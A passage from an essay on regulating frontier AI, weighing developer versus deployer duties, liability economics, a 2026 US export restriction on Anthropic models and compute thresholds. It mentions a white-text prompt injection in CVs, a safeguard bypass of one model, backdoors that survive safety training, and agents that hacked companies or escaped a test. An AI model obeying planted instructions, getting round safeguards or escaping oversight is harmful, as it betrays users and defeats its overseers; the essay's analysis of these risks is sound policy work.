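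A sample of a dangerous virus is the opposite case. It supplies the material itself, which no book can do, and its worst use is an epidemic. Scientists need samples to develop vaccines, but a vaccine takes months at best and a virus can spread in weeks. Nobody can intercept an infection once it is spreading through a city, so keeping the sample locked up is by far the best chance of preventing the harm. Synthetic DNA has weakened that protection because it removes the need for an infectious sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen.

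A frontier model can do so many things that no single judgment of hazard covers them all. Most of them, such as drafting a letter about a parking fine, raise no concern. Governments worry most about help with biological weapons and help with hacking, and the judgment differs between the two.

### Help with biological weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. The result matters because people used to think this skill came only from years of laboratory work. Someone using the model's advice would still need a laboratory to carry out the experiments.

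The best evidence on what a model adds comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested models that are now obsolete. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Researchers can't lawfully have volunteers make a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. It is unclear whether models mainly turn novices into threats or help experts work faster.

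OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that an international group of experts recently warned that better AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Attackers still need materials, equipment and skill, so the size of the added risk remains very uncertain.

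Some of the danger lies outside frontier models. Scientists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, and in one survey only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. In an early demonstration, researchers needed only trivial changes to get a tool meant to make molecules less toxic to make them more toxic. General-purpose agents can now operate tools like these for people who couldn't have used them alone.

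The same abilities also help defenders. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. But a therapy has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it helps anyone, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Interception looks more promising because companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, though this works only if nearly all of them do it.

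Bengio's first step is also a little too sweeping, because capability does not have to serve every goal equally well. A developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this filtering resisted later tampering ten times better than protections added after training. Filtering may also make the model worse at legitimate biology, but a company can still build a model that is excellent at tax law and poor at virology.

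### Help with cyberattacks

There is much more evidence on hacking, and it points both ways.

By early 2026, attackers were using AI for much of their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80 to 90% of the effort. Its statement that AI could not yet carry out whole attacks on its own is out of date, since the agents in the summer's test incidents broke into real companies without a person directing each step. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on incident records up to the end of August, rates the harm from misuse as substantial and says incidents are increasing rapidly. Such records also grow when journalists become more interested in AI, so they are a rough guide to how much misuse occurs.

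On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that their software did only what a typical attacker could already do.

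Someone who wants to regulate only uses can fairly take comfort from this, because good passwords and prompt updates still work. But a technology can also add to a threat by reducing the effort an attack takes. A burglar who can try every door in a city overnight is a bigger problem than one who can try ten, even if both use the same crowbar. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had already warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents for this reason (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so its November reassurance may not last.

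The number of known software flaws has risen even more sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of flaws by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July VulnCheck put the exploited share of AI-discovered flaws at about 1%, and that one of its researchers concluded AI was so far helping research more than exploitation.

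That is good news for defenders, but if the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include about 1,400. These numbers don't measure how many organisations suffered, because attackers can use a single flaw in a popular program against thousands of them.

Google's researchers, who appear to count more strictly, also found an increase. They recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, about 11 a month (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after an update, work out what the update fixed, and attack users who have not installed it.

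Each software fix may also reveal the flaw it repairs. A bank that installs updates within hours can keep up with attackers, but a small clinic that takes months falls behind. Organisations can at least stop an attack or recover from it by blocking the intruder, shutting down a server or restoring files from a backup. This is much harder if the target is a power grid.

| | What it adds | Worst use | Does defence keep up? | Interception at the point of use |
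|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Little beyond what everyone has | Finding published instructions | Yes | Usually possible |
| Encryption software | Strong secrecy | Hiding a planned crime | Yes, and gains more | Possible for the crime, not the messages |
| Pathogen sample | The material itself | An epidemic | Too slowly | Almost impossible after release |
| Frontier model, biology | Expert advice, of uncertain value | An epidemic | Too slowly | Possible while the attacker is buying materials |
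| Frontier model, hacking | Speed and low cost | Damage to critical services | Only where updates are quick | Often possible |

Evidence of actual misuse is strongest for hacking, where the damage is usually repairable, and weakest for biology, where the damage could be the worst. A legislator who waits for equally good evidence in both fields will therefore act on biology last.

### Measuring the added risk

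Many critics of developer duties accept that some capabilities are dangerous but insist that someone first measure what a particular model adds. The demand is sound, because without it a regulator could hold back a useful model that provides no information people couldn't find in a textbook.

Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. Suppose each new release raises the chance of a certain kind of attack to 10% above that of the previous release. Each release looks acceptable beside its predecessor, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect. Comparing models only with their rivals also creates an awkward incentive, because once one company has released a dangerous capability, every competitor can truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing. A regulator would do better to compare each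 model with a fixed starting point as well as with its rivals.

Bengio would require developers to supply the missing measurements. His comparison with medicines holds only in part, because a drug company can give its product to patients and count who recovers, but nobody can run a trial of bioweapons. A developer can test a model on stand-in tasks and invite outsiders to attack its safeguards, which provides evidence but not proof. No capable model could meet a legal requirement for proof, but treating a lack of evidence as reassurance would give companies a reason not to look for hazards. The law should require more evidence when a release can't be reversed, as with open weights.

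### The American restriction of June 2026

The US government soon had to make this judgement in a hurry. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

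The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

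The law firm considered both the claim and its breadth new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of online software in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. The department had also never used the regulation on particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

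The two sides disagreed about what happened when Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much milder result. The technique had led Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, several found the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

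This is a dispute over the first criterion. If Anthropic is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and recalling the model was a mistake. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. Its account also fits how quickly the government backed down.

On 26 June the department allowed certain American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan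 (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Export control was a poor instrument because nationality is a bad guide to who will attack a hospital's computers, and the order as written left American criminals free to use the model. But the government had few other options. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) observes that without broader safety rules, the department may be able to act only through private, one-off orders. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. This matters even to people who don't want the law to restrict releases, because an alarmed government may intervene anyway, and without a standing rule the developer cannot know in advance what it has to show.

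### The printing press

At the Vivatech trade fair in Paris, LeCun attacked the order and compared it to banning the printing press. He argued that the press let everyone read the Bible and made people smarter, and that generative AI does the same. Kitson reports that LeCun saw the ban as a way of keeping control, but expected it to have little effect because many Chinese models are open.

The comparison is a fair criticism of this particular order. The order cut off translators, students and programmers around the world because a few people might misuse one ability. It also cut off defenders, who use the same ability to find and repair flaws in their own software.

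The comparison is less convincing as an argument against all control of models. A printed book gives every reader the same text and leaves them to apply it, while a model can examine one company's software, find a weakness and write the program that exploits it. A rule that stops a model from writing attack programs for strangers still lets them read anything they like about computer security.

In biology that line is harder to draw, because advice about a failed experiment is knowledge, and a student with a harmless project needs the same advice as someone with a harmful one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* supports proportionate limits on exceptionally dangerous instructions, but warns that too much secrecy can hold back public health and independent safety research. It suggests giving verified users wider access, which is more intrusive than selling books to anyone but much less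 intrusive than banning the press.

Open models limit what restricting a hosted model can achieve. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Holding back a hosted model may therefore delay public access to its abilities by only some months, until a similar model is available for download. That delay is still useful if defenders get the model first and fix the flaws it finds, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners.

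Bengio shares LeCun's fear that control of AI will end up in too few hands. In his December 2023 statement he proposed several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, which would share what they learned and could help defend against any of their systems that went wrong. He would still keep the weights of the most capable models off the open internet, leaving them with a few supervised laboratories. LeCun would call that a smaller monopoly, which would be a reasonable objection if the same few governments chose who could use the models.

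## Deciding who should carry the duty

Bengio would place the main duties on developers, while LeCun would place them on the companies that make and use the products. The right choice may depend on the hazard. For each one, a legislator can ask who can reduce it, what that would cost, and whether fear of a lawsuit would be enough to make them do it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. He wanted the loss to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party pays even if it did nothing blameworthy, because it is in the best position to prevent the next accident.

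Job applicants have found that they can write "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white page, where a language model will read it but a manager won't. Suppose, using invented figures, that the laboratory could train its model to ignore such instructions for $20 million. Otherwise, each of the 2,000 companies that deploy the model would have to build its own filter for $50,000, or $100 million in total. If both methods work equally well, the laboratory is the cheapest cost avoider, and giving it the duty saves $80 million. With fewer than 400 deployers, separate filters would be cheaper.

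The laboratory could pass the cost on by adding $10,000 to each customer's bill, and every customer would still save $40,000. Companies can sometimes arrange this without a law requiring it. Dewees (1992), in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*, recalls the economist Ronald Coase's point that if the law is clear, there are few parties and bargaining costs little, the parties will negotiate an efficient solution whoever is liable. But here there are 2,000 deployers, and each would like the others to pay for a safeguard that protects everyone. The honest applicant who drops down the ranking has no part in the negotiations.

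The cheapest avoider may not be the party with the cheapest safeguard, because the harm that remains also counts. Suppose the white-letter trick would cause $300 million of harm if nobody acted. The laboratory's training costs $20 million and would prevent half of the harm, leaving $150 million, for a total of $170 million. The deployers' filters cost $100 million and would prevent 90% of it, leaving $30 million, for a total of $130 million. The deployers are now the better choice, although their safeguard costs five times as much.

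The reason for having the employer check for bias in hiring is different. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the supermarket's tool recommends 60 of 200 men for interview but only 36 of 200 women. To tell whether the gap is discrimination, someone has to know what the job required, which applicants met those requirements and whom the managers hired. The supermarket has those facts and might do the check for $5,000. The laboratory would have to collect the files and learn about the jobs, at perhaps $40,000 per employer. For 2,000 employers, the checks would cost $80 million instead of $10 million, and some employers would refuse to hand over their files. The software firm should still test the tool before selling it, but that test cannot show what one store's managers do with the ranking.

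These examples assume that each party knows what the others' precautions cost. Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Least Cost Avoidance*, explain that the principle can fail when two parties cannot tell which of them is the cheaper avoider. Each may hope that the other will prevent the harm, and that a court will blame the other if neither does. A laboratory and a software firm can easily be in this position, since neither sees the other's budget. A rule that names one of them in advance removes doubt about who must act, though the legislator may name the wrong one.

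### When liability is not enough

Knowing who should act does not settle how to make them act. The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after harm with safety rules before it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which came out as a journal article in 1984, identifies four conditions that decide between them:

1. **Knowledge.** If the private parties know more than the regulator about the risk, liability is better because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. If the regulator knows more, a rule is better.
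2. **Ability to pay.** A company that could never pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it, so the case for a rule is stronger.
3. **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** The same is true if victims are unlikely to sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts become involved only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that never hurt anyone.

A laboratory knows its own model far better than a civil servant does, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than regulation for much of what the laboratory does. A regulator that cannot tell risky firms from safe ones also has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. But a government may have information that no laboratory has, for instance about which pathogens a terrorist group is trying to obtain. If companies underestimate a danger because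 they lack such information, a rule can correct their mistake.

Victims of AI may have the same trouble in court as victims of pollution. Dewees explains that pollution victims traditionally had to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their illness. Even if a factory had provably raised the local rate of lung cancer by a third, no patient could have won, because three out of every four cases would have happened anyway and the chance that the factory caused any particular one was only 25%. Now suppose that an open-weight model increases break-ins at hospitals by a third. Each hospital could show only a 25% chance that the model caused its break-in, even if it could prove that the model was capable of the attack. Shavell has proposed making defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, here a quarter of each loss, but Dewees reported in 1992 that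 courts had not widely accepted the idea.

The administrative cost depends on how many parties the regulator must supervise. In a hypothetical example, inspecting 2,000 deployers at $1,000 each costs $2 million a year. If ten of them cause harm and each lawsuit costs $100,000, litigation costs half as much. Even at $500,000 per inspection, a country with six frontier laboratories would spend $3 million inspecting them, which is little compared with the damage a severe misuse could do. Liability therefore saves the most money where there are many deployers and the harm is modest.

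A legislature can also use both. Shavell put the conditions into a formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident causes harm h, society wants to minimise

x + p(x) × h

The company has assets y, and the probability that someone sues it after an accident is q. It minimises

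x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

The two formulas agree only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, in which case liability alone produces the right amount of care. If the company is likely to escape payment altogether, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the rule. Shavell found that between these extremes, a rule and liability work best together. The regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

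For a wealthy developer, that suggests a moderate legal minimum and full exposure to lawsuits. But courts make mistakes, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts can discourage companies from entering a market or inventing things. A safety standard can encourage useful activity if companies that meet it face smaller penalties or no lawsuits. This answers part of Ng's worry about the motor manufacturer, who could meet the standard and know what liability to expect.

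*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a bargain. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Those that met a heightened standard of care would not be liable for harm caused by customers who misused their models. In Shavell's terms, the bargain gives up the care that liability produces beyond the required minimum, so its value depends on how good the standard is. The loss is small for a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe, and larger for one that could pay for most of the harm its customers do.

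### Injurers who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the term "judgment proof" for someone who cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. The numbers can be startling. Consider an imaginary AI company with $5 million in assets and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm:

- The expected harm is $10 billion ÷ 10,000, or $1 million a year.
- The company can lose no more than its $5 million, so its expected liability is $5 million ÷ 10,000, or $500 a year.

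Suppose a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve the risk, preventing $500,000 of expected harm. The company ought to buy it, but doing so would reduce its expected liability by only $250, so an owner who cared only about money would refuse. Even this calculation overstates the incentive that liability creates, because it assumes that the victims always sue and win.

Stricter liability doesn't help. The court cannot collect more than $5 million from the company, whether it demands proof of carelessness or holds the company liable for everything. That limit would be the same if the damages doubled to $20 billion.

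Large companies can also create this problem by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, or by buying a risky component from a small supplier. In New York, some taxi owners borrowed so heavily against their licences that crash victims could collect little. A similar arrangement would be easy in AI, where a company that rents its office and computers can fine-tune an open-weight model and give the result away.

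Shavell (2005) examines two remedies, minimum assets and compulsory insurance. A minimum-assets law would bar companies with less than a certain amount of money from doing dangerous work. This gives every company in the field something to lose, but it also shuts out careful small companies whose work would have been worth the risk. A $10 billion threshold would shut out nearly everyone, an extreme version of what LeCun fears from regulation.

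Insurance lets small companies stay in the market. A policy that covered all $10 billion would cost the imaginary company at least $1 million a year. If the insurer could see that the $100,000 safeguard worked, it could cut the premium to about $500,000, so the company would buy the safeguard. But with cover of only $1 billion, the premium would start at $100,000 and the safeguard would save just $50,000, so the company would again refuse to buy the safeguard. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked, it would have no reason to reduce the premium.

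An insurer would also need a reliable estimate of the 1-in-10,000 chance. Car insurers can draw on records of millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. For hazards of this size, a rule that applies before any harm occurs is hard to avoid, because it governs the company's conduct however much money the company has. This argument barely applies to the supermarket, which can easily pay damages to a rejected applicant.

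### How a weak rule on product makers can backfire

So far, each party has decided on its precautions separately. But a developer may also respond to a rule that applies only to its customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a game-theoretic model of that response. It has a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular purpose, like the software firm in the supermarket example. They act in this order:

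1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue. The developer's share is δ, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The developer chooses how much performance and safety to build into the general-purpose model.
4. The specialist adds more of either, or of both.
5. Customers pay for the finished product, and the two companies divide the revenue as agreed.

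Either company can withdraw if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything. Customers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer, so both companies may invest in safety even if no rule requires it.

The simplest version leaves out performance. The developer brings safety from zero to a level b₀, and the specialist raises it to the final level b₁. If revenue equals b₁ and both companies face the same costs, their profits are

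Developer: δ × b₁ − b₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product has a safety of 0.5. Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 0.4, which is less than the product already has. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it can contribute nothing, save its own costs and still collect half of the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and makes a small profit, so it stays in business. But it has no reason to go beyond 0.4, so the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

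| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50, specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rows for no rule and for a rule on both companies come from Laufer and colleagues. The other rows apply their formulas with the revenue still shared equally. In their example with a minimum safety level of 0.49, the companies renegotiate the split, and the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue while the specialist only breaks even, but safety is 0.49 under both splits.

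That is a fall of 2%, less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. With equal sharing, the fall approaches 25% if the regulator sets the minimum just above 0.375. Below that level, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version without performance, some weak standard on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies share the revenue. The damage tends to grow with the developer's share.

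A strong standard on the specialist does not reduce safety. If the minimum is at or above the level the companies would have chosen anyway, safety cannot fall below that level unless they abandon the product. In the table, a minimum of 1.00 for the specialist alone doubles safety. Adding a minimum for the developer leaves safety unchanged but divides the burden more fairly, and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. The law makes this possible by making both companies' promises credible. With a simple promise, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it had promised once the developer had paid for its part.

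Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired again. In games that regulated only the specialist and varied the cost of improving both qualities together, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist. In an example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and reduced the total safety of all three.

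### Where the model may not fit

The result depends on several assumptions, and some suit AI better than others.

**Customers pay for safety.** Without a rule, this is the developer's only reason to contribute. It is plausible when the buyer suffers from the fault, as when a coding tool leaves holes in the buyer's own software. It is less plausible when the harm falls on someone else. The supermarket, for example, may pay nothing extra for a tool that treats rejected applicants fairly. If the developer contributes nothing without a rule, it has nothing to cut, so even a weak rule on the specialist could only help.

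The model measures safety on a single scale and adds the two companies' contributions, so it assumes that one company's contribution can replace the other's. That is true of the filter against white letters, which either company could build, but not of the employer's bias check, which the laboratory could not have done, or of a flaw hidden in the training data, which the software firm cannot repair. If the laboratory neglected such a flaw, the firm might have to choose between breaking the law and giving up the product.

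The model assumes that the specialist either complies with the standard or leaves the market, but a real specialist may cheat or mistakenly believe that it complies because its test is bad. The regulator would also need to measure the safety of the finished product, which is feasible for a product that reads scans but much harder for a chatbot.

Laufer and colleagues assume that costs rise smoothly. They use a quadratic cost function, though they expect the same result if costs rise more steeply. Many safeguards, however, cost a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so a developer that has already built a filter for its unregulated customers saves very little by withholding it from the regulated ones.

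The basic game has only one developer, so the specialist can't switch to another. With several developers, a specialist facing a legal duty might choose a safer model, and developers might then compete on safety. But Wang and colleagues stress that only a few companies supply the models everyone else depends on, so a small software firm may not have much choice.

The model is therefore better as evidence of a danger than as a forecast of any particular law's effects. Nobody can tell from it whether the duties in Colorado or the EU will make ranking tools less safe, because that depends on how much safety developers would have supplied without those duties. But it gives legislators a reason to check whether a rule on product makers lets the developer save money by doing less safety work, and to add a minimum safety requirement for the developer if it does.

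### What a deployer cannot find out

A duty on the developer can also make sense for ordinary harms, because deployers often know too little about the model to protect themselves. They see its outputs, but they usually cannot inspect its training data, and they cannot examine the internal workings of a hosted model.

For example, suppose the software firm tests its ranking tool on 500 sample CVs from a public collection and gets excellent results. The firm doesn't know that the laboratory trained the model on the same collection, including the correct rankings. The model may partly be reproducing answers from its training data, and it could do much worse on real applicants. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, but the laboratory could check for it by searching the training data for the collection.

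Someone might also have planted a hidden instruction in the training data, so that the tool works normally until a CV contains a certain phrase. Testing the tool from outside would reveal this only if a tester happened to use the phrase. Ball cites research showing that hidden, deceptive behaviour in models can survive safety training, and that simple probes of a model's internals can catch it. The software firm doesn't have the access needed to check the data or probe the internals.

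Developers also make small updates to their models almost every week, Ball notes, and do not announce all of them. If the firm tested its tool in March, an update in April could invalidate the result without the firm noticing. The laboratory could solve this by giving notice of changes and letting customers stay on the old version until they have repeated their tests.

Ball lists seven safeguards that he thinks only a frontier model's developer can take primary responsibility for. They include checking training data for security flaws, making the model resist jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests and publishing information about the model's risks. This is a judgement about how the industry works, and he concedes an exception for open-weight models, whose developers often cannot monitor how people use them. Any monitoring then falls to whoever runs the model. Open weights also weaken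 the argument about internals, because a deployer with the right skills can examine them. But a deployer such as a supermarket is unlikely to employ anyone with those skills, and publishing the weights does not reveal the training data.

Large customers can demand some of this information in a contract. A bank that spends millions on a model may get an audit and a promise of notice before updates, but a software firm with six employees will probably have to accept the standard terms. A legal duty to disclose helps small customers like that firm the most. It also makes the use-based rule work better, because Colorado's requirement that the firm pass on known limitations does little for the supermarket if nobody has told the firm about them.

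The argument justifies only a limited duty for developers to tell customers what they know and to run checks that nobody else can run. It doesn't show that a developer should be liable for every bad decision a customer makes with the model. Developers could bury the useful facts in hundreds of pages, or disclose details that help an attacker, so a legislator still has to decide what information deployers need.

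### The limits of foresight

Developers reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and liability usually depends on foresight. Wang and colleagues add that a developer may be unable to predict a particular outcome even when it can predict the general field of use. For example, a developer that knew employers would use its model could not have predicted how one software firm's fine-tuning would affect one supermarket's rankings.

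A laboratory can't predict every use of its model, which is a convincing reason not to make it answer for a supermarket's hiring. This is a much less convincing reason to oppose a duty to check the training data or to keep a test isolated from the internet, since the laboratory can do both without knowing who its customers will be. It can also predict that a few people will ask for help with a weapon.

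American product law already makes a similar distinction for component makers. Under the component parts doctrine, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier participated substantially in that work. A maker of sound brake cables isn't liable for a badly designed car. The distinction is harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning changes the part itself.

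Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should be exempt. Developers control the core of the system and decide what to release, and many other companies depend on them. What a developer can foresee is therefore a good guide to how far its duty should extend. It can reasonably be held responsible for faults in the model and for a short list of severe misuses that it can test for, while companies closer to the customer are responsible for what they have built and how they use it.

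The following table applies these tests to the main hazards. Where it lists more than one party, each has a different job, because companies that share a duty equally may each wait for the others to act.

| Hazard | Party best placed to act | Would liability alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in one employer's hiring | The employer checks its own decisions, and the product maker tests the tool before sale | Often, if applicants learn that software ranked them |
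| A diagnostic product that misses tumours | The product maker tests it on patients' scans, and the hospital supervises its use | Partly, but approval before sale prevents injuries that money cannot repair |
| A hidden fault in the model that affects many products | The developer checks its data and model, and warns customers | Seldom, because victims and deployers can hardly trace the fault |
| A customer's agent that exceeds its instructions | The product maker limits what the agent can do, the deployer supervises it, and the developer discloses known weaknesses | For modest damage, if the companies can pay |
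| An agent that escapes during a developer's test | The developer isolates the test and monitors the agent | Only if the victim can trace the attack and the developer can pay |
| Cyberattacks using a hosted model | The developer filters and monitors requests, and software owners repair their flaws | Seldom, because attackers hide and courts struggle to prove what the model added |
| Help with a biological weapon from a hosted model | The developer tests the model and blocks dangerous requests, and DNA suppliers screen orders | No, because the harm could exceed any company's assets |
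| Help with a biological weapon from an open-weight model | The developer tests before release and can withhold the weights, and DNA suppliers screen orders | No, for the same reason, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards |

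## Writing a duty for developers that leaves research free

Some of LeCun's objections to regulating development are objections to careless drafting. A broad duty could burden a doctoral student, stop a company from publishing its model weights, or tie the law to designs that engineers will soon abandon. A legislator who accepts some developer duty can avoid much of this by carefully choosing what triggers the duty, when it begins, what it requires and what is exempt.

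### Counting operations

The simplest trigger is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly give this number as a rate, "per second". The law treats training runs that reach the threshold alike, however long they take. If each chip completes 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips reach the threshold in about 116 days and 100,000 chips in about 23.

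A laboratory can estimate a model's total training computation before it starts, but that total is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 after using reinforcement learning to make it work through a question before answering. Such a model does better when it uses more computation to answer, and that computation isn't part of its training. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have stayed under the threshold.

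Counting the operations is also difficult. Suppose a laboratory spends 7 × 10^25 operations on its main training run, 2 × 10^25 on producing artificial training data with another model, and 2 × 10^25 on a failed stretch of training that had to be repeated. The main run alone is below the threshold, but the total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above it. Two states that define training differently could disagree about whether the same model is covered, and a laboratory near the threshold has an incentive to prefer the smaller figure.

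Anthropic's own records provide evidence against the threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a trigger of 10^26 alone misses capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) had reported in September that the state's SB 53 did not cover the break-in.

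*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out the later stages of training. But a commenter replies that Anthropic's statement is only about "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still catch the best models while missing others not far behind them.

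Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though outsiders cannot check the comparison while the other companies keep their figures secret.

### Measuring what the model can do

A capability trigger applies when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It targets the hazard that worries Bengio and applies even to cheap models.

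Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer who finds no dangerous capability would have no duties, and so would have a reason not to look. They add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous, and because one purpose of regulation is to find out, it would be odd to apply the law only after they know.

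Government testers could deal with the first of these problems, since a developer could no longer escape a duty by declining to test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the agencies couldn't test every model in the country, so they would still need another criterion for choosing which ones to test.

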